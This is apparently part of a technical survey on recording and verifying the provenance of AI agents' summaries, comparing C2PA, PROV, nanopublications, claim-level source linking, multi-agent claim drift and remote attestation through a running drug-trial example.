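If A copied P's sentence about older patients word for word, that would be a quotation. The notice might count as a primary source if P ran the trial, though PROV leaves that to each field's conventions. An ordinary summary is neither a quotation nor a revision, so A would probably record a plain derivation, which would be just as correct if the summary reversed the notice's findings.

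PROV is better at recording who wrote the history than at recording fidelity. A bundle is a named set of provenance statements that is itself an entity, so it can have its own provenance. C can put A's account in a bundle and attribute the bundle to A. This records A's claim that the summary derives from the notice without treating the derivation as a fact. It has the same structure as "A says that P says *t*" in the logic of "says".

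PROV doesn't define signatures, so A has to sign the bundle some other way for C to know that A wrote it. W3C's rules for validating a PROV record only check that the history is consistent, for example that no activity uses a text before it exists. An invented history passes if it is consistent.

### Nanopublications

C2PA and PROV record how a text was made. A nanopublication also contains the statement itself, in a form software can read. Researchers, mainly in the life sciences, developed the format so that people could publish, cite and combine individual findings without having to extract them from long papers.

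A nanopublication has three parts. The first holds the statement, usually as one or more short subject-verb-object sentences, such as "drug X reduces relapses". The second gives the statement's provenance, often in PROV's vocabulary. The third describes the nanopublication itself, including who created it and when. Nanopublications often carry a digital signature, and many have a web address that contains a hash of their content, so changing the content would also change the address.

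Keeping the last two parts separate makes a reader of a summary less likely to mistake A for the source of the finding or P for the author of the wording. P's notice belongs in the provenance of the statement, and A belongs in the publication details as the party that put the statement into this form. Creators can also publish a signed retraction of an earlier nanopublication, so A could withdraw its summary, but C would have to look for the retraction.

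The format itself creates a risk that A will leave out the limits of a finding. "Drug X reduces relapses" is a complete and valid statement even without an age limit. A could add statements that restrict the finding to patients under 65, but the format doesn't require this.

### Three records for agent A's summary

The tables below show simplified records for A's summary, "Drug X cuts relapses by a quarter". They assume that P's notice has a C2PA manifest, that A marks its own C2PA assertions as "created", and that C has the summary but not the notice. "A's word" marks an entry that C can't confirm without trusting A.

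In C2PA's format, A's manifest would contain:

| Field | Entry | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Hard binding | Hash of the summary | C can recompute it |
| Action | Created with an AI model | A's word |
| Software | Agent A, version 1 | A's word |
| Ingredient title | P's notice on drug X | A's word |
| Relation | inputTo | A's word |
| Ingredient manifest | Link to P's manifest, with its hash | C can check P's signature |
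| Validation result: signature | P's signature was valid | C can recheck it |
| Validation result: content | The notice matched P's hash | A's word |
| Signature | Made with A's key | C can verify it |

Software usually stores this record in binary. The crJSON format represents it as text that a language model can read, but C2PA describes this text as a derived view that nobody can verify independently. C should therefore run its own check on the original manifest rather than accept a JSON copy from A.

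In PROV, the record would be a bundle:

| Statement | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The activity "summarizing" used P's notice | A's word |
| "Summarizing" generated the summary | A's word |
| A was responsible for "summarizing" | A's word |
| The summary derives from the notice | A's word |
| A wrote this bundle | A's word, unless A signs the bundle separately |

As a nanopublication, it would look like this:

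| Part | Entry | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Drug X reduces relapses by a quarter | A's word |
| Provenance | Derived from P's notice | A's word |
| Provenance | Produced by summarizing | A's word |
| Publication details | Created by A | C can verify A's signature, if there is one |
| Publication details | Date of creation | A's word |
| Web address | Contains a hash of the nanopublication | C can recompute it |

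None of the entries is a claim that the summary is faithful. Suppose A had instead written "Among the trial's patients under 65, relapses fell by a quarter", which follows from the notice. In the C2PA record, the hash of the summary and the signature would change, but every other entry could stay the same. The PROV statements would not change. The nanopublication would contain a better statement, with a new signature and address, but its provenance would still read "derived from P's notice". C could not tell from any of these records which summary to trust.

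The full C2PA ingredient record has no field for this either. Google's *ingredient assertion.proto* (2026), code that follows version 2.4, lists 13 fields, including the title, the relation, the validation results and a thumbnail. The closest field is a free-text description. All three formats allow extensions, so A could add its own field and enter "faithful: yes". That entry would also be A's own claim, and an agent that had overlooked the age limit would enter the same thing.

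## Linking each claim in a summary to its source passage

A source link connects one claim (a single checkable statement) in A's summary to the passage in P's notice that A offers as support, so C can read a line or two instead of the whole notice. C2PA, PROV and nanopublication records can all name the notice as a source, but they don't have to link each statement in the summary to a specific sentence in it.

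*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes CAMS, a system that links each claim to its source passage while it summarizes a set of news articles. Guan separates what the method guarantees from what it only makes more likely, and measures how often individual steps fail.

### How CAMS builds a link

Some systems split a finished summary into claims and then search the sources for evidence. CAMS instead splits the sources into claims before it writes the summary.

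A language model would first split P's notice into its smallest checkable statements. One is that drug X cut relapses from 20% to 15% in adults under 65. The other, "made no difference in older patients", makes no sense on its own because it has no subject, so the model restores the missing context and rewrites it as "In P's trial, drug X made no difference to relapses in older patients."

For each claim, the model also copies the words in the notice that justify it. Ordinary software then finds their position by searching the notice for the copied string, because language models miscount positions and sometimes invent them. If there is no exact match, the software ignores differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation and looks for the most similar stretch of text, which must score at least 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Guan's tests, 88% of quotes matched exactly and the looser search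 matched another 9%. CAMS dropped the remaining 3%, along with their claims.

When there are several sources, CAMS groups claims with the same meaning. It first compares their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The embeddings of "30 killed" and "47 killed" are similar, so a second model has to confirm that each claim implies the other. CAMS keeps the position of every quote in a group, so one link can lead to several sources. In one of Guan's examples, a sentence about a drug recall links to three articles that each describe the recall as Class I, the most severe category. CAMS also looks for contradictory claims so that the summary can report both sides.

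CAMS then selects the groups to include, and a language model writes them up. The model must end every sentence with the identifiers of the groups it used, such as g3 and g7. Software looks these up in a stored table to find the matching positions in the sources.

Finally, another model checks whether the linked passages support each sentence as a whole, then splits the sentence into separate facts and checks each one, in case the writer has attached an unsupported clause to a supported one. If a sentence fails, CAMS looks for a better passage or rewrites the sentence. If it still fails after two repairs, CAMS deletes it.

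### What the method guarantees

Guan's provenance invariant guarantees that every sentence in the finished summary has at least one group identifier, and that every identifier leads to at least one stretch of source text. Each stretch is a triple (*k*, start, end), where 0 ≤ start < end ≤ the length of source *k*.

This guarantee holds however badly the models perform, because CAMS discards any claim whose quote it can't find and deletes any sentence whose identifiers it can't read. It stores the positions of the quotes it finds in a table, so no model has to guess where a link leads. Guan points out that the guarantee is easy to provide, since any system that requires identifiers and stores such a table would have it.

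But a link can lead to real text that doesn't support the sentence. Guan treats support as a goal, which the tests and repairs make more likely but can't guarantee, and lists five ways support can fail. The examples below apply these to P's notice.

| Failure | Example | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| The claim misreads its passage | "From 20% to 15%" becomes "to 20%" | 10% of claims lacked support from their own quote, or 6% after filtering |
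| The restored context is wrong | "Older patients" becomes "patients over 75" | 12% |
| The quote matches the same words elsewhere | The link leads to a sentence about drug Y | 4% |
| CAMS merges claims that differ | A claim about adults under 65 joins one about all adults | 3% |
| The support test is wrong | The test accepts a claim about all patients | Not measured directly |

For the last failure, Guan reports how well a model detected contradictions between claims. About 81% of the contradictions the model reported were real, and it found 65% of the real ones. Deciding whether a passage supports a sentence is a different task, so the figures are of little use for estimating how often the final test is wrong.

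The rates also can't be added into an overall error rate, since one claim can fail in several ways and later steps catch some failures. The most useful overall figure comes from three annotators who judged 255 claims from CAMS summaries and found that the linked text fully supported 89% of them. The other claims, about one in nine, had links to real text that didn't fully support them.

### How much the links help

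CAMS showed its clearest gain on statements that rest on more than one source. Guan took 450 statements that people had traced to two or more articles and measured what share of the supporting articles each system found. CAMS found 64%, compared with 38% for an earlier method that selects source passages and then writes from them. A system could raise this figure by citing more articles, so Guan also tested one that always added the second-best article. That system found 57% of the supporting articles, but 55% of its citations were right, compared with 75% for CAMS. Without the step that groups equivalent claims, CAMS found 31% of the supporting articles.

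Annotators also checked claims faster with CAMS, averaging 9 seconds per claim, compared with 14 seconds with the earlier method's shorter passages and 31 seconds when the system cited whole passages. Most of the roughly 3.4-fold speedup over whole passages came from citing shorter text, which doesn't require splitting the sources into claims.

CAMS costs about eight times as much to run as a single request to a language model and takes 65 seconds longer per summary. It saves a human reader 22 seconds per claim checked, so checking three claims makes up for the extra time. Because C is a program, the cost of reading may matter more than the time. C could also check a random sample of A's links rather than all of them.

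Choosing the evidence before writing a summary ensures that every sentence has a link, even if it does little to make the links more accurate. To test the effect on accuracy, Guan built a version of CAMS that wrote the summary first and added links afterwards. Its citations were correct 79% of the time, compared with 84% for the normal version. Guan considers these figures close and concludes that the accuracy doesn't come from the order. The version that added links afterwards also found no good enough passage for 11% of its sentences.

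All of these results are for English news articles. They may not apply to clinical trials, where a few words about age or dose can matter more than the rest of the sentence.

### How strict the support test should be

Suppose A links the claim "Drug X cuts relapses by a quarter" to the passage "drug X cut relapses from 20% to 15% in adults under 65". The passage is real and the link leads to the right place. The claim passes a lenient test, which requires only that the passage support part of it, because the passage reports a reduction of a quarter. A strict test should reject the claim because it omits the age limit.

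Results depend heavily on the choice of test. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and required them to support every claim with a word-for-word quote. Claude Opus 5 gave a genuine quote for 98.0% of its claims. The quotes supported at least part of the claim in 97.7% of cases, but all of it in only 37.1%. GPT-5.4 had a similar share of genuine quotes and fully supported 75.6% of its claims, and the best model reached 78.3%.

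A model can score low on the strict test even when its source supports its claims. In one answer, Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin in pregnancy "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quote gave only the dose and the purpose, not the week. When another model searched the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read, it found enough evidence to raise the fully supported share from 37.1% to 85.1%, so most of the shortfall came from quoting too little. C should therefore treat a failed strict test as a reason to read more of the source, not as proof that the claim is false.

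Zhang and colleagues call A's error "scope inflation", meaning that a claim covers more people than its quote does. It was rare in their study, accounting for 9 of Opus 5's 401 failures. But their test can't detect every case, because the judging model saw only the question, the claim and the quote.

Suppose A's quote stops after "15%". It still matches the notice word for word, but it no longer conflicts with a claim about all patients. Even a strict test would probably pass the claim, because the age limit is in the next four words of the notice, which the quote leaves out. Guan's annotators would have had the same problem, since they also saw only the linked text. Judging the quote alone is a fair way to measure whether a reader can check a claim quickly. But to decide whether to rely on the claim, C should give the test at least the full sentence, and preferably the paragraph around it.

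### Whether the passage alone gives the same answer

A different test is whether a passage is enough to reproduce what the model said. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran developed it in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) for cases such as journalists using a model to find officers' names in a 35-page police file. To check an answer, the journalists need to know which lines it came from.

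Let L(T, Q) be the answer that model L gives to question Q after reading text T. A set of sentences S taken from T counts as verifiable provenance if L(S, Q) is the same as L(T, Q) or equivalent to it. The set is minimal if removing any one sentence would change the answer.

Models were poor at identifying such passages themselves. The researchers asked three models to list the sentences behind an answer, using 500 questions from each of five collections. The listed sentences failed to reproduce the answer in 26% of cases for GPT-4o, 35% for GPT-4o mini and 47% for Gemini 2 Flash. The paper describes the failure rate as roughly half, which is accurate only for Gemini. All three models are old, and newer ones may do better.

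The researchers' system, BLIP, finds the passage by trial and error. It divides the text into 20 blocks, ranks them by relevance, and typically adds one block at a time until the model reproduces its original answer. It then deletes sentences as long as the answer stays the same. The final passages averaged 3% to 12% of the text, and finding one usually cost slightly more than answering the original question.

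BLIP keeps only passages that pass the test but, as with CAMS, a passage that passes may not support the answer. If someone asks when a paper was published, a line in its reference list about a different paper might contain the right year. If someone asks for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the 3 in that list alone reproduces the answer without justifying it. If the model's original answer was wrong, BLIP will find a passage that reproduces the mistake.

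In the drug X example, searching for a minimal passage could also remove the age limit, which is the fact C most needs. Suppose P had put the age limit in its own sentence, and A's model answered "a quarter" when asked how much the drug reduces relapses. If the model gives the same answer without that sentence, BLIP will delete the sentence as unnecessary, and C will receive a passage that still produces A's answer but lacks the age limit.

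### Numbers that must match a source value

Comparing two numbers doesn't require the judgement needed to decide whether a passage supports a sentence. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) uses this to build a stricter kind of link for figures from databases.

Each figure in the database has a record with an identifier, what it measures, whom or what it concerns, the date, the value and the unit. When a model writes a number, it must tag it with the identifier of the record. The software that displays the text then compares the written number *v* with the recorded value *v*\* under whichever of these rules the operator allows:

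- Exact: *v* = *v*\*.
- Rounded: both numbers are the same after rounding to a set number of decimal places.
- Alias: the numbers match after allowing for a unit such as "K" for thousand.
- Tolerance: *v* differs from *v*\* by no more than a set amount or percentage, and the text includes a word such as "about".

In Solatorio's example, the World Bank's figure for economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 is 5.69201612823412%, and a model writes 5.69%. The software shows a warning if the rule requires an exact match, but the number would pass if the rule allowed rounding to two decimal places. A number without a tag gets no mark. Because the software adds the marks, the model can't make a false number look verified by writing a tick beside it.

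If P published its trial results in this form, A could write "from 20% to 15%" and both figures would pass. "A quarter" would fail because it isn't in P's data. Solatorio leaves calculated figures to future work and suggests checking them by repeating the calculation on verified values. That would confirm "a quarter" but would not address the missing age limit.

A sentence can be false even when its number exactly matches the record. Suppose A writes "drug X cut relapses by 15%" and tags the number with the record for the relapse rate among patients who took the drug. That rate is 15%, so the number passes, although relapses fell by a quarter. Solatorio states that the check covers only the numbers, not the reasoning around them. If P's record limits the figure to adults under 65, though, C can still find that limit by reading the record carefully, even though A left it out.

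### What the summary leaves out

Source links can show that each claim in a summary has support, but not that the summary includes everything important, because every link starts from something in the summary. A's summary makes no claim about older patients, so it has no link about them to test. A could write "Among the trial's patients under 65, relapses fell by a quarter", link it to the right words and pass the strictest test without telling C that the drug made no difference in older patients.

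In medicine, omissions may be a larger problem than unsupported statements. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians reviewed 147 AI-written summaries of patient records and found 46 important omissions but only 5 unsupported statements. The difference was smaller in another evaluation it cites, where 47% of emergency department summaries by GPT-4 had omissions and 42% had unsupported statements.

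To find an omission, a checker has to start from the source. C could split P's notice into its two claims and see that only one appears in A's summary, but that works only because the notice is so short. A summary of a long report leaves out most of its claims, so the checker has to decide which of the missing ones matter.

OmitEHR learns what belongs in a summary from those that doctors wrote before language models were in wide use. Its developers compared the notes from thousands of hospital stays with the doctors' summaries and trained a model to predict which sentences a doctor would include. For a new patient, the system has a language model check whether the AI-written summary covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and flags any that are missing.

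Two clinicians reviewed the top ten flagged sentences for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician considered 56% of the sentences to be important omissions, an average of 5.6 per summary, but both agreed on only 28%. Even doctors looking at the same record often disagree about what a summary should have included. The study doesn't show how many omissions the system missed, because that would have required clinicians to read every record in full.

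CAMS has no comparable check. Its extracted claims covered 81% of the facts in human-written summaries, so some important facts were lost before it selected what to include. It then gives priority to claims that appear in several sources. That is sensible for news, where the main facts of a story recur, but it could make CAMS more likely to omit a limitation that appears in only one of ten trial reports.

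A summary can also omit much more than a single fact. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, describe a summary of 60 articles, half about business and half about science. A map that placed similar articles close together showed that the summary drew almost entirely on one area and barely covered a group of 26 science articles. A reader who followed only the summary's links would have had no reason to open those articles.

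The same researchers asked 18 people to check summaries of 60 articles each. Everyone had links from the summary to the evidence, with labels showing whether the sources supported or contradicted each claim. Participants averaged 6.3 on ten tasks when the articles appeared in an ordinary list, and 8.6 when the screen arranged them by similarity or by their relation to the summary. Some of the largest gains came in identifying which topics the sources covered and how many articles discussed each one, where links from the summary are of little help. An agent may not need the visual arrangement, but it needs access to all the sources, including those the summary never cites.

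### When the source is private or has changed

C may not have access to the source. If A summarizes a confidential hospital record, C can read any quote A includes but can't confirm that it comes from the record or see what surrounds it. A link can also lead to another summary. If B cites only A, C also needs A's links to reach P's words.

A link from a claim to its source can depend on the reader having a copy of the source. Guan's published data contains about 320,000 claims with their positions in news articles, but leaves out the quotes to avoid republishing the articles. A program restores the quotes from the reader's own copy of the collection, so a reader without one can see the claims but not the text behind them.

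Positions also stop working when the source changes. If P adds a sentence at the top of its notice, everything below it moves, and A's link leads to the wrong words. If A stores the quote as well as its position, C can search for the quote. If C can't find it, either P revised the notice or A invented the quote. C can tell which only if A recorded a hash of the version it used and someone kept a copy of that version.

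Even if C finds the quote, P may have added a correction further down. C therefore needs the old version to judge whether A summarized the notice faithfully, and the current version to decide whether to rely on the finding now.

Solatorio suggests recording which version of a dataset a number came from, and using a Merkle proof to show that a value belongs to a large table. P could do something similar for a long text. It would hash each sentence, then combine the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, repeating this until one hash was left. P would sign that final hash. To prove that a sentence belongs to the text, A would supply the sentence and one further hash for each round of pairing, which is about ten hashes for a text of 1,000 sentences. C could then recompute the final hash and check it against P's signature.

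This would let A prove that P wrote a particular sentence without revealing the rest of a private document. But A would still choose which sentence to reveal. If the age limit were in the next sentence, C might receive only that sentence's hash and couldn't read it.

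## What happens to lineage over several rewrites

A link from A's summary leads directly to P's words. But C has B's brief, which is two rewrites away from P. In a larger system, the brief might draw on several summaries that also draw on each other. C then needs to know how many separate sources the brief draws on and how much of their content it keeps.

### Counting original sources

Lineage over several steps forms a graph. Each text has a record, and each record lists its parents, which are the records of the texts that went into it. Alpay and Alpay find a record's original sources with a recursive rule:

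- If record *r* has no parents, Roots(*r*) = {*r*}.
- Otherwise, Roots(*r*) is the union of Roots(*p*) over every parent *p* of *r*.

In other words, software follows the links back until it reaches records without parents, and lists each of those once. Suppose five agents summarize P's notice, some of them from an earlier summary, and B writes its brief from all five:

| Record | Parents | Original sources |
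|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Notice |
| Summary 1 | Notice | Notice |
| Summary 2 | Notice | Notice |
| Summary 3 | Summary 1 | Notice |
| Summary 4 | Summaries 1 and 2 | Notice |
| Summary 5 | Summary 3 | Notice |
| Brief | Summaries 1 to 5 | Notice |

The brief has five parents but only one original source. If C treated the five summaries as independent evidence, it would count P's trial five times. A sixth summary of the notice would not change the last column.

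The count depends on complete links, and missing links make the evidence look more independent than it is. If the agent that wrote Summary 5 doesn't record its parent, Summary 5 counts as an original source under the rule, and the brief seems to rest on two sources. If all five agents record no parent for their summaries, the brief seems to rest on five.

Even with complete links, two original sources may not be independent. P might publish two notices about the same trial, neither citing the other. The links also don't show how much each parent contributed, although *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) gives each link a weight that estimates this.

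Giving C the graph doesn't guarantee that C will use it well. Alpay and Alpay tested a very small model, with about half a billion parameters, on 32 invented cases, asking each question twice with the answer options in a different order. When they added five copies of a summary that contradicted the original record, 21 of the 64 answers changed, even though labels identified the copies as summaries of that record. A single copy changed 19. The model was unreliable even without an added summary, since swapping the options changed its answer in 19 of the 32 cases, so the result is weak evidence about better models. Still, it would be safer for C's software to count the original sources than to rely on C's model to discount repetition.

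### How citations made a hypothesis into a fact

Scientists had this problem long before AI agents did. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces the claim that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages them. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations between them. Those citations formed 220,553 different chains from paper to paper that supported the claim.

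There were only a few experiments behind these chains. Four papers with data supporting the claim came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these experiments. Four review articles from one research group were part of 95% of the chains, though they contained no new data on the question.

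Counting original sources would have reduced the 220,553 chains to a handful of experiments. But it would not have shown that the supporting experiments came from the same laboratory, and it would have missed experiments with contrary results that nobody cited.

The wording also changed from one paper to the next. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it while stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. In another case, three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although it had found no β amyloid in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Within ten years, those three citations had led to 7,848 chains of citations supporting the claim.

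Greenberg studied only one claim, and citation bias varies between fields. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern in 51 studies of lung surgery for bowel cancer that has spread, where an article questioning the operation received only two citations. *Selective citation in scientific literature* found a milder bias in research on the chemical bisphenol A, where papers reporting harm were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than papers that did not.

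### A relay of five agents

*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) tested what happens when AI agents pass claims along a chain. The test used claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, that the dataset's Wikipedia evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Five agents in a row each had to write "a concise verified summary" for the next, but received no new evidence to check the claims against.

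The agents ran on five small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some chains used one model for all five steps, while the mixed chain always used Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite, in that order.

Cao and Dou ran two versions of each chain. In the first, each agent received only the previous agent's text. In the second, each claim came with a record of its status, source, evidence and history, and the agent had to return the claim and the record as separate JSON fields. Another model compared every output with the original claim and counted the two as equivalent if each implied the other.

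| Step | One model, text only | One model, with record | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.7% | 98.1% | 93.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 68.9% | 97.3% | 90.3% | 100% |
| 3 | 65.8% | 97.1% | 79.3% | 100% |
| 4 | 64.0% | 97.0% | 41.6% | 95.8% |
| 5 | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |

The one-model figures are averages over the five models. The mixed chain starts higher because Qwen went first and changed few claims. If Qwen did equally well at the start of its own chain, the other four models averaged only about 70%.

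By the end of the mixed chain without records, 29% of outputs had added information to the claim, 21% contradicted it and 12% had lost it. Some of the contradictions may have been true, since nobody had established that the original claims were. Even then, a reader at the end of the chain would not learn what the first agent had received.

More than half of the mixed chain's loss after the first step occurred at Mistral. The order of the models never changed, so Cao and Dou can't separate the effect of the model from that of its position, but their other results point to the model. In the version with records, Mistral received claims that were still equivalent to the originals, yet it returned the full record only 64.6% of the time. Granite, one step later, did so 99.9% of the time. One weak model may therefore matter more than the number of steps. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which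 studied chains of translations, found that adding languages or models often increased distortion, but a longer list of models is also more likely to include a poor one.

*Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes a way for a receiving agent to account for weak steps. It borrows from the study of hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, which scholars judge partly by who passed them on. Each claim keeps an unbroken list of the people and programs that handled it, and normally gets the grade of the least reliable one. A model that writes new text can raise the grade by repairing an earlier error, but only if other evidence supports the repair, and only up to the model's own grade. A step that only extracts or shortens text can't raise the grade.

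### Did the record help, or did the agents just copy?

With records, every output in the first three steps of the mixed chain was equivalent to the original claim, and a separate measure of their distance in meaning was 0.000. The agents probably copied the claim word for word, or nearly so. The JSON format encourages copying because the claim sits in its own field beside others that the agent must return unchanged.

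Cao and Dou didn't test the same format without the source and history, so they can't say which part of the record helped. They leave that to future work.

Copying works well when an agent only has to pass on a sentence, and if it copies a whole signed text exactly, the signature stays valid. But A has to shorten P's notice and B has to turn the summary into advice, so neither can copy everything. The experiment gives agents a good reason to copy individual claims instead of rephrasing them, but it doesn't show that attaching a record makes a real summary more faithful.

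The record was less stable than the claim. In the one-model chains, agents returned the complete record in 84% to 94% of cases at each step. Those figures compare each output with the record that the agent received, so they don't show how many records stayed complete through the whole chain. If failures had occurred at random, about 60% would have stayed complete through all five steps, though the true share would be higher if the same models or claims kept failing. In the mixed chain, the share that stayed complete throughout can't have been more than 64.6%, even though the rate at the last step was 99.9%.

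Keeping the record outside the text that models rewrite would be safer. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) tested this on compaction, in which an agent's software replaces a long working history with a short summary. In the failed cases, the summaries contained no complete item of the lineage behind the answer. When software looked up the lineage in a separate record, the model recovered it in all 40 cases. It did equally well whether the lookup returned JSON or prose, so in that test having the complete record mattered more than the format. With a short history, the model also scored 40 out of 40 from the plain transcript. This was a small test, and the paper doesn't claim that a separate record generally makes answers more accurate.

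A summary of fixed length can hold only so many facts, however good the model that writes it. Alpay and Alpay prove that if a history contains *n* independent yes-or-no facts, and a later question may be about any of them, a summary needs at least *n* bits to guarantee a correct answer. An agent that keeps working but never lengthens its summary must eventually lose some facts, possibly including where a claim came from. A separate record avoids this problem because it can keep growing.

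### Whether the damage compounds

In the one-model chains without records, 74.7% of claims survived the first step and 62.7% survived all five. The second step reduced the number of equivalent claims by about 8%, and the fifth by 2%. If every step had lost the same share of claims as the first, about 23% (0.747⁵) would have survived all five.

One possible reason is that the claims that survive the first rewrite are the easy ones. A model may also have little left to change once a claim is in the wording it tends to produce. The figures are also averages over five models, and the weaker ones may lose most of their fragile claims early, leaving mainly claims that the stronger models handle well.

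The mixed chain didn't settle in this way, and some changes keep building up even with one model. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models paraphrase sentences five times in a row and compared each version's expressed certainty with the original's. In scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. In radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, whereas simple compounding would predict 67%. The share that became less certain stayed almost flat, so it didn't offset the growing share that became more certain.

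In one example, a report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for what an X-ray showed, and a single paraphrase made it the explanation. Greenberg found the same change in citations. Larger models were not reliably better. When paraphrasing medical text once, Claude Opus 4.7 raised the certainty of 17% of sentences, compared with 20% for Haiku. A language model judged these changes. Its judgments were closer to the average human judgment than a typical annotator's were, although the annotators often disagreed with each other.

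*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on longer documents, using pairs of editing tasks that should cancel out. For example, a model might split a set of accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference is damage. The documents came from 52 fields, including recipes, music notation and computer code.

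After 20 edits, the three best models had lost an average of 25% of the content. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after the first pair of edits and 71.5% after ten pairs. It would have scored about 56% if it had kept declining at its initial rate. Its score continued to fall more slowly, reaching just under 60% after 100 edits.

These averages make the decline look smoother than it was. Most pairs of edits did little harm, but a few lowered a document's score by 10 points or more, and those few accounted for about 80% of the total loss. GPT 5.4 had at least one such failure in 55% of its 20-edit runs. C is therefore likely to receive some documents almost intact and others badly damaged, so it needs to find the bad step rather than assume that every rewrite does the same damage.

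Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones more often altered it. Alterations are harder to notice than deletions, because a recipe that lists 800 grams of butter instead of 200 still has every ingredient. The models in the study are no longer the latest, and progress has been fast. The tested version of GPT 4o, 16 months older than the GPT 5.4 version, scored only 14.7% after 20 edits.

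More steps can also improve a text if later agents see more than the previous agent's output. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) built chains in which every agent saw the original question and all earlier answers. Over three agents, a score for unsupported or false content fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The agents were answering questions rather than summarizing a source, so the scores aren't comparable with Cao and Dou's. But access to earlier material matters for summaries too, because B can restore the age limit if it reads P's notice as well as A's summary.

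### Finding the step where an error entered

If C has all the intermediate texts, it can look for the step that went wrong. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents a method that starts with a claim in the final text and works backwards through the graph.

Suppose B's brief repeats A's sentence "Drug X cuts relapses by a quarter". VeriTrail would check it as follows:

1. A language model looks for relevant sentences in the text that B used, which is A's summary. It returns their numbers, and software discards any number that doesn't exist, so the model can't invent a sentence as evidence.
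2. A model judges whether the evidence fully supports the claim. A's summary does.
3. VeriTrail moves back to the text that A used, which is P's notice, and repeats the check. The notice limits the benefit to patients under 65, so it doesn't fully support the claim.
4. The last text that supported the claim was A's summary, so the error probably entered there.

The brief also recommends the drug for all patients. Neither A's summary nor the notice contains that recommendation, so VeriTrail would trace it to the brief.

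In a larger graph, VeriTrail follows only the texts that provided evidence, as long as the claim has support. This makes it practical for large systems, one of which produced more than 100,000 intermediate texts in the study. After a negative verdict, it widens the search to every text used to produce the ones it has just checked, in case it missed something.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on summaries of 22 books and on answers drawn from 1,479 news articles. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims and the share of unsupported claims that a method classifies correctly. VeriTrail reached 84.6% on the books and 83.0% on the news. The best alternative, which searched the original text for passages similar to each claim and judged the claim from those, reached 76.5% and 74.0%. VeriTrail used a version of GPT-4o from 2024, so a current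 model might do better.

Users have to choose how many negative verdicts in a row VeriTrail needs before it rejects a claim. With one, it caught 86.5% of the unsupported claims about books, but fewer than half of the claims it flagged were unsupported. With three, it caught 70.8%, and about three quarters of its flags were right. Some false alarms came from missed context. In one case, the model found a statement that Nike's clothing sales had fallen but missed the heading "North America" several lines above, so it rejected a correct claim about that region.

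The book summaries came from summarizing sections and then summarizing those summaries. VeriTrail traced about 20% of the errors it caught to the first round, 47% to the middle and 32% to the final summary. In Cao and Dou's one-model chains, by contrast, the first step did the most damage, possibly because the relay agents only rewrote a single claim, while the later steps for a book merge many texts. The breakdown is less certain than the overall accuracy because human annotators judged whether the final claims were faithful, not where the errors entered.

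VeriTrail also relies on a correct graph. If A took a statement from a press release but recorded only P's notice as the source, VeriTrail would find no support for the statement in the notice and would report that A had made it up.

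## Proving how a summary was produced

C still has only A's word that A's model read P's notice and nothing else. A could support this claim with an attestation, which is a signed statement about how a text was produced, such as which program ran on which input. C has more reason to trust the attestation if the signing key belongs to someone other than A's operator.

### Remote attestation

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that neither the rest of the machine nor its owner can read or change. Engineers call this feature a trusted execution environment and the isolated area an enclave. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement about what ran in the enclave so that a distant reader can check it.

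Suppose A's operator runs a summarizing program *f* in an enclave:

1. When the operator loads *f*, the hardware computes a hash of its code, called the measurement, *m*. Changing a single line of the program gives a different *m*.
2. The program reads P's notice *x* and produces the summary *r*. It may also use a private input *s*, such as the operator's own prompt.
3. The program hashes *x* and *r* together and passes the result, *d*, to the hardware.
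4. The hardware signs a document that contains *m* and *d*. Certificates link its key to the company behind the platform, such as Intel or Amazon.
5. C verifies the signature and the certificates. It works out *m* from the published code of *f*, hashes its own copies of the notice and the summary, and compares both results with the document.

If everything matches, C knows that *f* received this exact notice and returned this exact summary. With A's C2PA record, C had to trust A about the software version and the match with P's hash, but here C relies on the hardware for both.

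This works only if the code is public. The hardware signs whatever value of *d* the program passes to it, so a program could pass the hash of a text it never used. C, or someone C trusts, has to read the code and confirm that *f* summarizes *x* and then hashes it.

The private input is another gap, because the attestation would still be valid if that input contained a press release about drug X or an instruction to leave out any limits on who benefits. To close this gap, *f* would have to refuse private inputs. Alternatively, *f* could include a hash of *s* in *d*, which would at least let C notice when the private input changes.

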